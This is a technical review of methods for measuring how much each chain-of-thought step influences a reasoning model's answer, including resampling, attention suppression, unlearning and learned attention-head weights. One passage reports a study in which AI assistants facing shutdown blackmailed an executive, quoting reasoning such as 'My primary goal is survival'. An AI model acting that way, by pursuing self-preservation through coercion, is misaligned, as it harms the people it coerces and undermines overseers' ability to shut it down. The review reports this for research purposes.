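The values are 5, 6, 7, 7 and 8, with no visible gap, although Basu and Chakraborty say that the cut-off of 7 follows a natural break in the results. Small differences in either direction could change the classification of several results.

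The smallest model is their main example of divergence. Its difference on mathematics is zero, yet they report that removing a single sentence changed its answer 55% of the time. They conclude that the model uses its reasoning through position rather than content. The condition that fails would then again be that the heads suit the task. However, their main results list 55% as the average for a group of small models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters, so the figure may not belong to this model.

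Shuffling also keeps every sentence, so a head that attends to "820" can do so in either version and give the chain of thought the same total attention. A difference of zero therefore doesn't show that attention is purely positional. Replacing the sentences with equally long ones from another problem would be a better control, and measuring attention to each sentence separately would show whether the head's attention follows a sentence to its new position.

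## Measuring a step's influence by intervention

To judge whether an attention score is a faithful proxy for a step's influence, researchers need a reference score from an intervention. Different interventions can rank the same steps very differently, mainly because they treat the later text differently. Keeping that text as the model first wrote it estimates the step's direct effect, while having the model regenerate it estimates the total effect. Making the model answer immediately leaves the later text out and measures only what the model can answer at that point.

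### Forced answers and resampling

Bogdan and colleagues compared these approaches on a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. They chose ten competition-style problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each. The 20 traces averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens.

For the forced-answer score, they stopped the trace after each sentence, added the words "Therefore, the final answer is" and sampled 100 answers. They then compared the answers before and after the sentence using the KL divergence, which is 0 when two distributions match and grows as they move apart:

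KL(P, Q) = Σ P(answer) × log [P(answer) / Q(answer)]

Calculations scored highest. This test puts plans at a disadvantage because the model has to answer before it can carry them out.

Resampling gives the model that opportunity. For each sentence, Bogdan and colleagues compared the final answers of rollouts that kept the sentence with those of rollouts in which the model restarted just before it and wrote something else. The rollouts that keep one sentence also supply the replacements for the next, so 100 rollouts per position are enough.

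The model often replaces a sentence with one that means the same thing, so they turned the sentences into vectors with a small embedding model and kept only the rollouts where the original and its replacement had a similarity below the median, about 0.8. They call the filtered score counterfactual importance.

Suppose a model is adding the numbers from 1 to 40, and 90% of the rollouts that keep the pairing plan end in the correct answer, 820, while 10% end in 800. When a different sentence replaces the plan, the split is 50–50. The score is 0.5 × log(0.5 / 0.9) + 0.5 × log(0.5 / 0.1) = 0.51. A mistake that reduced the success rate from 50% to 10% would also score 0.51, so the score doesn't show whether a step helped.

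One of the ten problems asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first multiplies five digits by four and gets 20, but the correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 needs only three binary digits. In sentence 13, the model suggests converting the number to decimal first, and its chance of success rises sharply. Forcing an answer at that point doesn't reveal the sentence's influence, because the model doesn't reach 19 until 28 sentences later. One replacement sampled for sentence 13 also proposed converting to decimal and led to the right answer. The filter excludes that rollout, which would otherwise count as evidence that sentence 13 made no difference.

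Across all the traces, plans and expressions of doubt had higher counterfactual importance than recalled facts and calculations. The same pattern appeared in an 8-billion-parameter model. This fits the idea that a calculation is nearly inevitable once the plan is in place.

The filter leaves few usable rollouts for predictable sentences, and Bogdan and colleagues warn that scores based on fewer than ten are unreliable. Noise also pushes the scores up, because the KL divergence can't be negative. With two possible answers, a sentence with no effect has an expected score of about 0.01 if there are 100 rollouts on each side, and about 0.055 if only ten replacements pass the filter. This bias would raise the scores of calculations, which are among the most predictable sentences, so it doesn't explain why plans scored higher.

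Measuring influence this way takes a lot of compute. A 144-sentence trace needs 14,400 rollouts. If they average half the length of the original trace, the model generates about 30 million tokens to score one trace.

### Receiver heads and attention suppression

Bogdan and colleagues then looked for a signal in the attention weights that takes less compute to obtain. They used kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a few values lie far from the rest, to measure how unevenly each head's attention falls on earlier sentences. The heads with the highest kurtosis are the receiver heads.

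The heads' kurtosis scores on one half of the problems correlated at 0.67 with their scores on the other half, so some heads consistently act as receiver heads. The top 16 also tended to focus on the same sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60. But randomly chosen heads correlated at 0.45, so much of this agreement isn't specific to receiver heads. Sentence position could explain the shared agreement, since it affects attention in many heads.

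Receiver heads attended most to plans, expressions of doubt and checks, and least to calculations. Resampling gave a similar order, except that checks had low counterfactual importance.

The third method, attention suppression, intervenes by blocking all attention from later tokens to one sentence, in every layer and head, while keeping the text fixed. The score is the change in the model's predictions for each later sentence. Because the text is fixed, the effect can't pass through a change in what the model writes, but it can still pass through the hidden states of the sentences in between. The model never encountered such gaps in attention during training, so some of the effect may be general disruption.

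### Why the scores agree so weakly

| Scores compared | Average rank correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver-head attention and resampling | 0.22 | 0.17 to 0.30 |
| Receiver-head attention and suppression | 0.19 | 0.10 to 0.28 |
| Suppression and resampling, all sentence pairs | 0.20 | 0.12 to 0.27 |
| Suppression and resampling, fewer than five sentences apart | 0.34 | 0.27 to 0.40 |

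The resampling score in this table measures a sentence's effect on later sentences, not on the final answer. It is the change in the probability that a later sentence, or a close paraphrase of it, appears. In a problem about page numbers, for example, a plan to count the 4s in the units place raised the probability of the sentence "Starting with the 4's" by 39 percentage points. For the comparison with attention, Bogdan and colleagues averaged the size of these changes over sentences more than four places later. The figure of 0.22 therefore doesn't measure how well attention predicts a step's effect on the answer.

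The correlation was positive in 18 of the 20 traces, so the association is probably real, but it is weak. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, a rank correlation of 0.22 means attention and resampling put about 57% of sentence pairs in the same order.

Noise must account for part of the gap. Random error pulls a correlation towards zero:

observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(reliability of score 1 × reliability of score 2)

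A score's reliability is the correlation between two independent measurements of it. Attention weights for a fixed text have no sampling error, so their reliability is 1. If the resampling score had a reliability of 0.5, the true correlation would be 0.31. For the true correlation to be 0.7, the resampling score's reliability would have to be only 0.10, so scores from two fresh sets of rollouts would be barely correlated. Such low reliability seems unlikely for a score that averages over many later sentences, but Bogdan and colleagues don't report the reliability.

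The scores also measure different things. Suppression estimates a direct effect and resampling a total effect, and the two interventions agree no better than attention and resampling do. Their agreement rises to 0.34 for nearby sentences, which have less text between them to carry indirect effects. The difference between direct and total effects would explain that rise, but effects on nearby sentences may also be larger and so easier to measure. I expect both explanations play a part, and that reducing noise alone would not close most of the gap.

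Bogdan and colleagues suggest only that receiver-head scores may be useful because they take so little compute. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026), a paper on making a model's reasoning harder to copy through training, goes further. It uses receiver-head attention alone to find "thought anchors", Bogdan and colleagues' name for the most influential steps, and says that this score "identifies which sentences are influential". A correlation of 0.22 with a different outcome is weak support for that claim.

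### Removing the receiver heads

Bogdan and colleagues also tested whether the model needs its receiver heads. They removed receiver heads from the model, which has 1,920 heads in total, and ran it 16 times on each of 32 problems. As a control, they removed equal numbers of other heads from the same layers.

| Heads removed | Accuracy without receiver heads | Accuracy without other heads |
|---|---|---|
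| None | 64.1% | 64.1% |
| 256 | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| 512 | 27.7% | 37.3% |

Removing 128 heads of either kind made no significant difference. The gap of almost ten points at 512 heads is significant, so receiver heads seem to matter more than other heads. But the gap appears only when the model has lost more than a quarter of its heads and is badly damaged. The test also provides little evidence about individual sentences, because a head can be useful for reasoning even if the sentences it attends to most aren't the most influential ones.

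A follow-up posted on a forum removed 20 receiver heads and repeated the resampling, using one problem and 12 rollouts. Plans then had higher counterfactual importance and calculations had lower, whereas removing 20 random heads reduced the scores of nearly every kind of sentence. With so few rollouts, a sentence that has no effect still has an expected score of about 0.08, even before the filter discards any rollouts, so the shift could easily be noise. The post also reports no significant effect in another 14-billion-parameter model.

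### Deleted content that comes back

If we remove the pairing plan and let the model continue, it may produce the plan again two sentences later. The answer then stays the same, so the plan looks unimportant. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues measure how often this happens. Their procedure replaces a sentence, searches the new text for the sentence most similar to the original and, if the similarity is above a threshold, resamples from there. A sentence's resilience is the number of rounds before its content stops reappearing.

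A second score compares the original sentence only with rollouts in which nothing similar appears later. Macar and colleagues applied both scores to a scenario in which an AI assistant learns that it is about to be shut down and that the executive responsible is having an affair. They used 20 traces ending in blackmail from each of four reasoning models. Under ordinary resampling, all kinds of sentences had roughly equal importance. When the comparison excluded rollouts in which the content returned, plans stood out as more important. Alarming statements about survival, such as "My primary goal is survival", disappeared after one to four rounds of resampling and had almost no effect on the decision.

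The stricter comparison can be biased because it selects rollouts by what happens after the change. Short rollouts have fewer chances to repeat the deleted idea, so the filter will tend to keep them. If short rollouts also lead to different decisions than long ones, the score includes that difference in the deleted sentence's influence.

Macar and colleagues also argue that replacement text should come from the model itself, at that point in the trace. In the blackmail scenario, inserting handwritten sentences or sentences from other traces changed the outcome little, while resampled ones sometimes eliminated blackmail entirely. The evidence from mathematics is less clear. The table gives the share of insertions that had no effect on the text immediately after them:

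| Inserted sentence | Blackmail | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 9.2% |
| From another model | 26.1% | 24.2% |
| From the same model in another context | 27.6% | 22.5% |
| Resampled at that point | 11.4% | 32.3% |

On mathematics, the model ignored resampled sentences most often and handwritten ones least often. This result covers only the model's immediate reaction, not its final answer, but it suggests handwritten edits may be less of a problem for mathematical reasoning than for decisions like blackmail.

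### Deleting or masking a step in a fixed text

Resampling costs too much for most uses, so other researchers keep the later text fixed. AttriCoT, the method of Wei and colleagues, describes the log probability of each step t as a sum of contributions from everything before it:

log probability of step t = constant + Σ β(i, t) × present(i)

Here present(i) is 1 if part i of the earlier text remains and 0 if the researchers have deleted it. The coefficient β(i, t) is the influence of part i on step t. The parts include both question sentences and reasoning steps, and the log probability is an average per token.

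By default, AttriCoT deletes one part at a time and runs the model once on each shortened text. This gives as many distinct measurements as unknowns, so β(i, t) is the fall in log probability when part i is deleted, unless an optional penalty shrinks it. If the average log probability of a step falls from −0.2 to −0.9 without the pairing plan, the plan's influence on that step is 0.7. Each run measures one deletion's effect on all later steps, so the number of runs grows only in proportion to the length of the trace.

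AttriCoT adds up the steps' separate contributions, so it can't represent two steps that can substitute for each other, and gives both a coefficient near zero. A version that also deletes random pairs of steps improved the results only slightly. It still fits a sum, so it can't represent that a pair matters even though neither step matters alone.

Wei and colleagues tested the rankings by deleting the top-ranked parts, up to 20% of the earlier text, and measuring how far the log probability of the later text fell. Higher scores in the table mean a larger fall. The results are for grade-school word problems:

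| Ranking method | Llama 8B | Qwen 14B | Qwen3 8B, distilled | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttriCoT | 231 | 217 | 139 | 167 |
| Attention suppression | 196 | 182 | 123 | 161 |
| Judgement of a 120B model, given an example | 136 | 143 | 62 | 72 |
| Attention change in one layer | 107 | 87 | 66 | 58 |

The test favors AttriCoT over suppression because both the test and AttriCoT delete text and measure log probability. The method in the last row is more relevant to attention labels. It sets a step's attention weights to zero in a single layer and passes the result through a small network to predict the output. Even with the best layer, it scored less than half as much as AttriCoT. This shows how much a shortcut can lose by leaving out most of the network, though it doesn't test raw attention scores.

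Deletion also shifts the position of everything that follows. Khandoga, Yuan and Sankarapu (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Credit*, avoid this by replacing a span with an equal number of placeholder tokens. They measure the fall in the log probability of the final answer and use it to give influential spans more weight in training. On the same kind of word problems, three models of 1.7 to 3 billion parameters gained 0.8 to 1.1 points over equal weighting:

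| Weighting | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen2.5 3B | Llama3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| By measured influence | 84.3 | 86.7 | 78.9 |
| Equal | 83.4 | 85.6 | 78.2 |
| Random | 82.5 | 85.8 | 78.1 |
| Reversed | 81.9 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

The gains were small, and at the end of training only Qwen2.5's was statistically significant. But reversing the weights gave the worst result on all three models, which is some evidence that the scores carry useful information.

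Their ranking is almost the opposite of the one from resampling. Chains of calculations were 11 times as common among the most influential spans as among the least influential, while text that set up an equation was less common among the most influential. The difference between direct and total effects can explain this. Once the model has written the calculations, masking the plan changes little, even if the model would never have made those calculations without it. A late calculation may also contain the answer, which the model can then copy. Khandoga and colleagues count a span as critical if masking it lowers the log probability by more than 500. That drop is implausibly large for a short numerical answer, so the scores may cover more text than the answer or use a different scale.

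### Testing for decorative steps

In the running example, the check "41 × 20 = 820" makes no difference as long as the multiplication before it is right. It could still rescue the answer if the multiplication were wrong. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* tests for both possibilities by measuring each step's effect twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with small random changes to the numbers in all of them:

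score = ½ × (|effect with intact earlier steps| + |effect with altered earlier steps|)

Each effect is the probability of the model's original answer with the step intact minus its probability with the step's own numbers changed. The model has to answer immediately after the step. Suppose the check raises the probability of 820 from 0.93 to 0.95 when the earlier steps are intact, and from 0.10 to 0.60 when they are altered. The score is the average of the two effects, (0.02 + 0.50) / 2 = 0.26, whereas testing only with intact earlier steps would give 0.02.

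The researchers call a step decorative if its score is 0.005 or lower. They studied eleven models, some far larger than those in most of this research. On competition-style mathematics, nearly 60% of one 35-billion-parameter model's steps were decorative, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6, a much larger model. Removing the lowest-scoring half of a 120-billion-parameter model's steps largely preserved its accuracy, but removing high-scoring steps quickly reduced it.

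These percentages probably overstate how much of the reasoning is idle. Plans tend to score low on any test that forces an answer, including this one, and later steps did score higher on average. Changing numbers also works better for calculations than for plans, which may contain no numbers. And if the model is already almost certain of the answer, no step can change the answer's probability much.

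The researchers also trained a 30-billion-parameter model on 300 of its own traces with half the steps removed. Accuracy stayed at 88% while the average length fell from 732 tokens to 488. That is a reduction of one third, although the paper reports 66%, possibly because the shortened traces are about 67% as long as the originals.

In another experiment, they subtracted the average hidden state of low-scoring steps from that of high-scoring ones, and added the difference to the hidden states of a step that contained an error. A 7-billion-parameter model that had been ignoring such errors then gave a wrong answer in 55.0% of cases. Adding a random direction instead did this in 4.0% of cases, and multiplying the attention to the step by 100 in one layer did it in 6.2%. Adding the difference also raised attention to the step by an average of 193%. So attention seems to rise when the model makes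 more use of a step, but raising attention alone rarely makes the model use it. In a Llama model on the same problems, however, scaling attention changed 24.8% of answers, while adding the difference changed only 17.6%.

### Unlearning a step

Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit*, change the model instead of the text. They argue that attention and entropy describe how a model behaves at a step, not whether its answer depends on that step. They also see problems with changing the text. If the model writes the rest again, it may compensate for the change, and if the rest stays fixed, it may still contain what the deleted step supplied. Their score, interventional step credit or ISC, works as follows:

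1. Give the model the text before the step and make it answer at once.
2. Train a temporary copy of the model, for five small updates, to make the step less probable after that text. A second training term keeps the copy's predictions on other traces close to the original's.
3. Give the copy the same text and measure how much its confidence in the same answer has changed.

ISC = |average log probability of the answer before unlearning − the same average after it|

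If the answer is a single token and its probability falls from 0.6 to 0.2, the score is log(0.6 / 0.2) = 1.10.

The model never reads the written step in this procedure. ISC therefore assumes that, before writing a step, the model has formed some internal version of it and of the reasoning to follow. That may hold for easy or predictable steps. But if the model can use a result only after writing it out, unlearning that step may not change an answer the model gives before writing the step.

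The answer in step 1 may also be wrong, and a large change in the model's confidence in a wrong answer still counts as high credit. ISC also doesn't show whether that confidence rose or fell. Li and colleagues are right that an attention weight doesn't measure dependence, but ISC measures how much an early guess depends on the model's ability to produce the step, which is different from the influence of the step's text. Comparing ISC with resampling would show how much the two quantities differ, but they don't do this.

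Two controls address whether unlearning simply damages the model. In the first, Li and colleagues took a high-scoring and a low-scoring step from each of 100 traces and measured how often unlearning the step changed the model's answer, beyond what chance would produce. The answer changed much more often for the high-scoring steps. This is reassuring but partly circular, because a step scores high when unlearning it changes the model's confidence in an answer.

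In the second control, which is more independent, the model attempted 25 unrelated problems after unlearning, all of which it had previously solved four times out of four. Accuracy was similar whether it had unlearned high-scoring or low-scoring steps, so general damage doesn't seem to explain the difference. However, problems this easy might not reveal slight damage, and the control doesn't show whether unlearning one step also weakens related steps in the same solution.

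### Interventional credit against attention

Li and colleagues compared ISC with AttnPO's attention score and with step entropy. They took 50 correct traces from a 7-billion-parameter model, removed growing shares of the lowest-scoring steps under each method, and had the model answer from what remained. They always removed the step that stated the answer, so the model couldn't copy it. ISC generally preserved accuracy best, especially when they removed a large share of the steps.

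This is a fairer test than AttriCoT's, because deleting text isn't the intervention that defines ISC. But it is small, with one answer for each of 50 traces, so the standard error is about seven points when accuracy is near 50%. Li and colleagues also show the results only as curves, and they removed equal shares of steps, not of tokens. If ISC tends to keep longer steps, it leaves the model more text, as happened in the step-entropy experiments. AttnPO divides attention by a step's length, so it has no built-in tendency to keep longer steps.

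Unlearning every step during training would take too much compute. Li and colleagues therefore scored the steps of 1,000 correct traces per model once, labelled the top 40% as important, and trained a separate 4-billion-parameter model to predict the labels from the text. Their training method then follows the same two rules as AttnPO. It gives unimportant steps less of a positive advantage and shields important steps from a negative one. The averages cover six mathematics benchmarks:

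| | Accuracy, 1.5B | Tokens, 1.5B | Accuracy, 7B | Tokens, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.5 | 7,754 | 69.4 | 6,557 |
| TLMRE (length penalty only) | 62.2 | 4,046 | 73.7 | 4,233 |
| AttnPO | 61.8 | 3,114 | 73.1 | 2,922 |
| ISC labels | 62.9 | 3,319 | 73.9 | 2,491 |

On the smaller model, ISC labels gave 1.1 points more accuracy than AttnPO, but responses were 7% longer. On the larger model, they gave 0.8 points more accuracy, and responses were 15% shorter. The larger model's result is better evidence for ISC because both accuracy and length improved.

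The rows for TLMRE and AttnPO match the averages in *ATTNPO* exactly, so Li and colleagues probably copied them from that paper instead of retraining both methods. Their own measurements of the untrained models differ slightly from those in *ATTNPO*, by 0.8 points of accuracy on the larger model. An accuracy gap of about one point between the two methods could therefore come from differences in set-up.

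In a more controlled comparison, Li and colleagues kept their training method but replaced unlearning with simple perturbation of the steps, as in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*. Accuracy was similar, but unlearning produced shorter responses and raised a combined score for accuracy and brevity from 0.80 to 0.90. At equal accuracy, that increase corresponds to saving about 10% of the original length. They don't report the same experiment with AttnPO's labels or with random ones. Either would show how much of the result comes from the labels rather than the rest of the training.

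### The interventions compared

The compute figures below are for one trace of 100 steps and use the number of samples or updates in the original experiments. A forward pass runs the model once over existing text, which takes much less compute than writing a new continuation.

| Intervention | What it estimates | Cost | Main artefact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced answers | Change in what the model can answer at once | 10,000 short answers | Misses plans that need further work |
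| Resampling with a filter for meaning | Total effect, compared with a different step the model might have written | 10,000 rollouts | Deleted content can return, and predictable steps have few usable rollouts |
| Resampling until the content stays away | Total effect of the content never appearing | More than 10,000 rollouts | Selects rollouts by what happens after the change |
| Attention suppression | Direct effect on predictions of the later text | About 100 forward passes | Puts the model in an unfamiliar state and can miss duplicated facts |
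| Deletion with the later text fixed | Direct effect on the probability of later steps | About 100 forward passes | Leaves gaps in the text and can miss duplicated facts |
| Masking with placeholders | Direct effect on the probability of the answer | Up to 10 forward passes, for selected spans only | Favours steps that contain the answer |
| Changing numbers | Effect on an immediate answer, with earlier steps intact and altered | About 400 forward passes | Suits calculations better than plans |
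| Unlearning | Dependence of an immediate answer on the model's ability to produce the step | 500 parameter updates | Never uses the written step and may weaken related knowledge |

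## Weighting attention heads to predict ablation results

Most interventions need many runs of the model for every trace. Reading attention weights takes at most one run, but many heads are a poor guide to what a step does. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry) combines the two approaches. Its method, Attribution with Attention (AT2), measures the effects of ablations once to learn how much weight to give each head, then scores new text from attention alone. AttnPO instead selects heads by their agreement with language-model judges.

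### One coefficient per head

AT2 builds on surrogate models, which are simple formulas that imitate a complicated model. *ContextCite* (2024), an earlier paper that shares two authors with AT2, fits a surrogate to a single response. It removes random parts of the input, records how the probability of the response changes, and finds a score for each part such that the scores of the remaining parts add up to a good prediction of that probability. The scores apply only to that response, so each new response needs its own ablations.

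AT2 replaces them with a formula that works for any text:

attention(h, s) = average over response tokens of the total weight that head h gives to source s

score(s) = Σ θ(h) × attention(h, s), summing over all heads

A source is any part of the earlier text, such as a sentence of reasoning. The coefficient θ(h) can be negative. The method learns the coefficients as follows:

1. Take a response and divide the text before it into sources.
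2. Hide a random subset of them, each with probability one half. An attention mask makes the model ignore the hidden tokens in every layer and head, while the response stays fixed.
3. Record the probability p of the response and convert it to log-odds, log [p / (1 − p)].
4. Repeat this for 32 random subsets on each of 2,000 examples.
5. Adjust the coefficients so that, within each example, the summed scores of the visible sources correlate as closely as possible with the log-odds.

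Here is an invented trace with three steps and two heads. With every step visible, the response has a probability of 0.957. Hiding step 1 lowers it to 0.93, hiding step 2 to 0.55 and hiding step 3 to 0.80.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention from head A | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Attention from head B | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Plain average | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Fall in log-odds when hidden | 0.5 | 2.9 | 1.7 |
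| Score with θ(A) = 10 and θ(B) = −1 | 0.5 | 2.9 | 1.7 |

The plain average ranks the steps in exactly the wrong order, because head B gives most of its attention to the step that matters least. The learned coefficients put most of the weight on head A and a slightly negative weight on head B. The fit is perfect only because the example has two heads and convenient numbers. A real model has hundreds of heads, so AT2 needs many examples to separate their effects.

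Doubling every coefficient leaves the correlation unchanged. AT2's scores can therefore rank the steps of a trace, but their size doesn't show how far the log-odds would fall.

The effect of removing a position also depends on its value vector and on how later layers use the head. AT2 replaces both with one fixed number per head. This can correct for heads that later layers ignore or that track only wording, but not for value vectors that differ from one step to the next within a head.

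### Top-k drop and the linear datamodeling score

Cohen-Wang and colleagues use two measures of accuracy. The top-k drop is the fall in the log-probability of the response when the k highest-scoring sources are hidden:

top-k drop = log p(response, all sources visible) − log p(response, top k hidden)

In the example, AT2 would hide step 2 first, for a top-1 drop of log(0.957 / 0.55) = 0.55. Plain averaging would hide step 1, for a drop of only 0.03.

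The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests the whole set of scores. It takes many random subsets, adds up the scores of the visible sources in each, and computes the rank correlation between these sums and the actual probabilities of the response. A perfect set of scores gets 1.

Bad scores can still have an LDS well above zero. If the effects in the example add up, the plain averages have an LDS of 0.69 over all eight subsets, although they rank the three steps backwards. This happens because showing the model more steps usually makes the response more probable and also raises the sum of any positive scores. An LDS should therefore be compared with the LDS of random scores.

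### Results on a model's own thoughts

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. They attributed each sentence of its final response to its reasoning and to the passage in the question, if there was one. For the test, they sampled 400 reading questions that require some calculation and 400 survey questions about global issues.

On both measures, AT2 did better than gradients and averaged attention, and about as well as a surrogate fitted separately to each example with many ablations. AT2 and averaged attention use the same attention weights and differ only in the coefficients they use to combine the heads, so the gap between them must come from those coefficients. Attention can therefore carry information about the effects of ablation that plain averaging loses.

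In the same comparison on ordinary question answering and summarising, the loss depended heavily on the model. Averaged attention did quite poorly on Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, while AT2 still matched the per-example surrogates. The largest coefficients in that model were in the middle layers, but in the reasoning model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model they were spread more evenly, so there seems to be no simple rule for picking layers in advance.

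The gradient baseline was weak because it sums the absolute gradients at each token's embedding, which ignores whether a token supports or opposes the response.

Training AT2 takes about 64,000 forward passes. Scoring a new response then takes less than half the time of one forward pass, even if that includes recomputing the attention weights from saved hidden states. The per-example surrogates needed at least 32 forward passes for similar accuracy. AttriCoT, the method of Wei and colleagues, needs about 100 for a trace of 100 steps. Training AT2 therefore takes about as much compute as analysing 640 such traces with AttriCoT, if the texts are of similar length.

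Cohen-Wang and colleagues also kept only the passages with the highest AT2 scores and had the model answer again. Its answers to questions that combine facts from two passages improved, and by more than when they chose passages using averaged attention or a surrogate fitted to 32 ablations.

### The same method for images

Kang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*, fit the same kind of coefficients to models that reason about pictures. Their sources are regions of an image, and the text they explain is the model's reasoning, one span at a time. They also used 2,000 examples with 32 ablations each, which took about 4.5 hours on one GPU. These are their averages over five kinds of task for one 8-billion-parameter model:

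| Method | LDS | Top-5 drop | Seconds per 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| Averaged attention | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.020 |
| Input gradients | 0.64 | 0.76 | 2.80 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.71 | 0.89 | 2.60 |
| Token activation maps | 0.69 | 0.99 | 1.90 |
| Learned head weights | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.024 |

Averaged attention is only 0.09 above random scores on the LDS, while the learned weights are 0.41 above. The other three models show much the same pattern. The stronger baselines nearly match the learned weights, so the learned weights' main advantage over them is speed.

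Kang and colleagues also replaced the weighted sum with deeper networks, which predicted the ablation results no better. Any further gain therefore probably has to come from information that the attention weights don't contain.

### A test against annotated sources

Tang, Barke and Agarwal (2026), in *Tokengeist*, independently tested AT2's released coefficients. They used conversations in which an AI agent calls tools for a customer, and tried to recover which earlier turns each claim came from. They compared the results with a reference graph of sources that language models annotated and people partly checked. The table gives the F1 score for links between turns. "Traced back" means they repeated the attribution on the selected turns until they reached an original source.

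| Conversations and model | Averaged attention | AT2 | Averaged attention, traced back | AT2, traced back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConFETTI, Llama 8B | 39.5 | 39.6 | 72.1 | 71.2 |
| ConFETTI, Qwen 7B | 39.5 | 40.7 | 73.0 | 73.4 |
| TauBench, Llama 8B | 20.3 | 17.0 | 52.5 | 40.3 |
| TauBench, Qwen 7B | 20.6 | 19.1 | 55.0 | 62.8 |

In a single pass, AT2 has no clear advantage over averaging. With tracing, it is well ahead on TauBench for one model and well behind for the other. This is compatible with the earlier results, because the annotators recorded where information came from, not what would happen if the model couldn't see it. The models in these runs were also reading conversations they hadn't written. But the results do show that coefficients fitted to ablations aren't automatically better for other purposes.

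Tracing back through intermediate turns helped far more than the choice of head weights. In one conversation, an agent tells a customer that travel insurance will give a full refund. A single pass points to the previous turn, which only confirms the cancellation. It misses the health reason the customer gave five turns earlier, because an intermediate turn had already incorporated that information. The same problem arises in a reasoning trace when a late summary repeats an early result.

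### Redundant steps and the linear surrogate

Like AttriCoT, AT2 adds up the scores of steps, so it can't represent steps that substitute for one another. When two steps state the same fact, AttriCoT's single deletions give both a score near zero, but random ablations don't. Suppose the response keeps its full probability as long as one of the two steps is visible, and loses it otherwise. When a random subset hides one step, the other is also hidden half the time, so the average loss is one half. An ideal linear surrogate would give each step a score of 0.5.

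That score correctly reflects that the fact matters, but it doesn't match the effect of removing a step in either case. Removing one step from the full trace has no effect, and removing it when the other is already gone has the full effect. The score also shrinks as more steps repeat the fact. If five steps state it, the other four are all missing only one time in 16, so each step scores about 0.06. Reasoning models often repeat and re-check their results, so AT2 could undervalue the facts they return to most.

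*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by replacing all the tokens under study at once with end-of-sequence tokens and comparing that run with one on the original text. One backward pass then divides the total change in the response's log-probability among the replaced tokens. For each attention head, the method counts the changes in both the attention weights and the value vectors, and splits their joint effect equally between the two. The contributions can be negative and add up exactly to the measured change, so two statements of the same fact should share the credit.

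DeltaTrace needs no training, but each trace takes two forward passes and a backward pass. On a deletion test with mathematics problems, where lower is better, it scored 0.23, compared with 0.35 for the best of six other methods. Liang and colleagues didn't compare it with AT2. They attributed responses to words in the prompt, so DeltaTrace's accuracy on individual reasoning steps is unknown.

### What hiding a step measures

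AT2 can only be as good as the ablations it learns to predict. Those ablations hide a step but keep the later text, much like the attention suppression of Bogdan and colleagues, which agreed only weakly with resampling. So even if AT2 predicted the ablations perfectly, its scores might be weak evidence of what the model would have written without the step.

The ablations are also severe. Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained AT2 with single tokens as sources, so on average half the tokens were missing at random. They later hid whole sentences and the coefficients still worked well, which is reassuring. However, their main text describes a mask that makes the model ignore tokens, while an appendix describes setting attention scores to zero. These can have different effects, depending on whether the remaining weights are renormalised.

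Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) raise another objection to deletion in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*. If a model has already learned a fact in training, removing a passage that states the fact barely changes the output, so the passage gets a low score even though it supports the answer. They compared rankings from four attribution methods before and after training a model on some of the material. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the overlap between the rankings from before and after training was only 0.36 to 0.43, where 1 is perfect agreement. Top-k drop and the LDS can't reveal this problem because they also rely on removal.

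Trinh and colleagues didn't test AT2, but it learns from the same kind of evidence. The low score is correct if the label is meant to show whether the model needed the passage, but wrong if it is meant to help somebody find evidence to check.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out that attention has its own limitation, because a model attends to whatever helps it form its whole prediction, not just the token it writes. If it gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, it probably attends to text relevant to both. A step that supported a rejected answer could therefore get a high attention score.

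### New models and new tasks

The coefficients are specific to one model, because a head in one model has no counterpart in another. The AT2 page on PyPI, a repository of Python software, offers ready-made coefficients for a few popular models, but anyone working with a different model has to run the ablations again. Tang and colleagues could test only the four model architectures for which coefficients were available.

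Reinforcement learning makes this harder because it changes the model at every update. The head rankings in *ATTNPO* stayed stable over 1,000 training steps, but they were based on agreement with judges. Cohen-Wang and colleagues don't test whether AT2's coefficients stay accurate as a model trains.

Within one model, the coefficients transferred well between tasks. AT2 did about as well after training on general law, logic, English and mathematics problems as after training on the test tasks. But Cohen-Wang and colleagues limited the reasoning and response together to 4,096 tokens and excluded examples in which the model hadn't finished thinking by then. Traces on competition problems are often longer, and contain more of the repetition that a linear surrogate handles badly. The results also concern the influence of reasoning on the final response, so a trainer who wants to know how one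 reasoning step affects the next would have to check the coefficients against new ablations.

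## Checking step labels before using them

AT2's coefficients may need new ablations when the task or the model changes, and other step labels can fail in similar ways. A trainer can check a label in this order:

1. State what the label should measure and how training will use it.
2. Choose a reference, a slower and more trusted measurement of the same quantity.
3. Estimate the reference's own noise.
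4. Compare the label with simple controls, such as a step's position.
5. Test it on problems and models that played no part in its design.
6. Test it again as training changes the model.

It helps to fix the pass marks before seeing any results, because almost any label beats some baseline by some amount.

### A reference that fits the label

The reference for checking a step label depends on what the label means. Correctness labels need to be checked against errors marked by people, and value or advantage labels against rollouts from the model that wrote the trace. Necessity labels need to be checked against one of the interventions compared earlier, chosen according to whether the later text is allowed to change.

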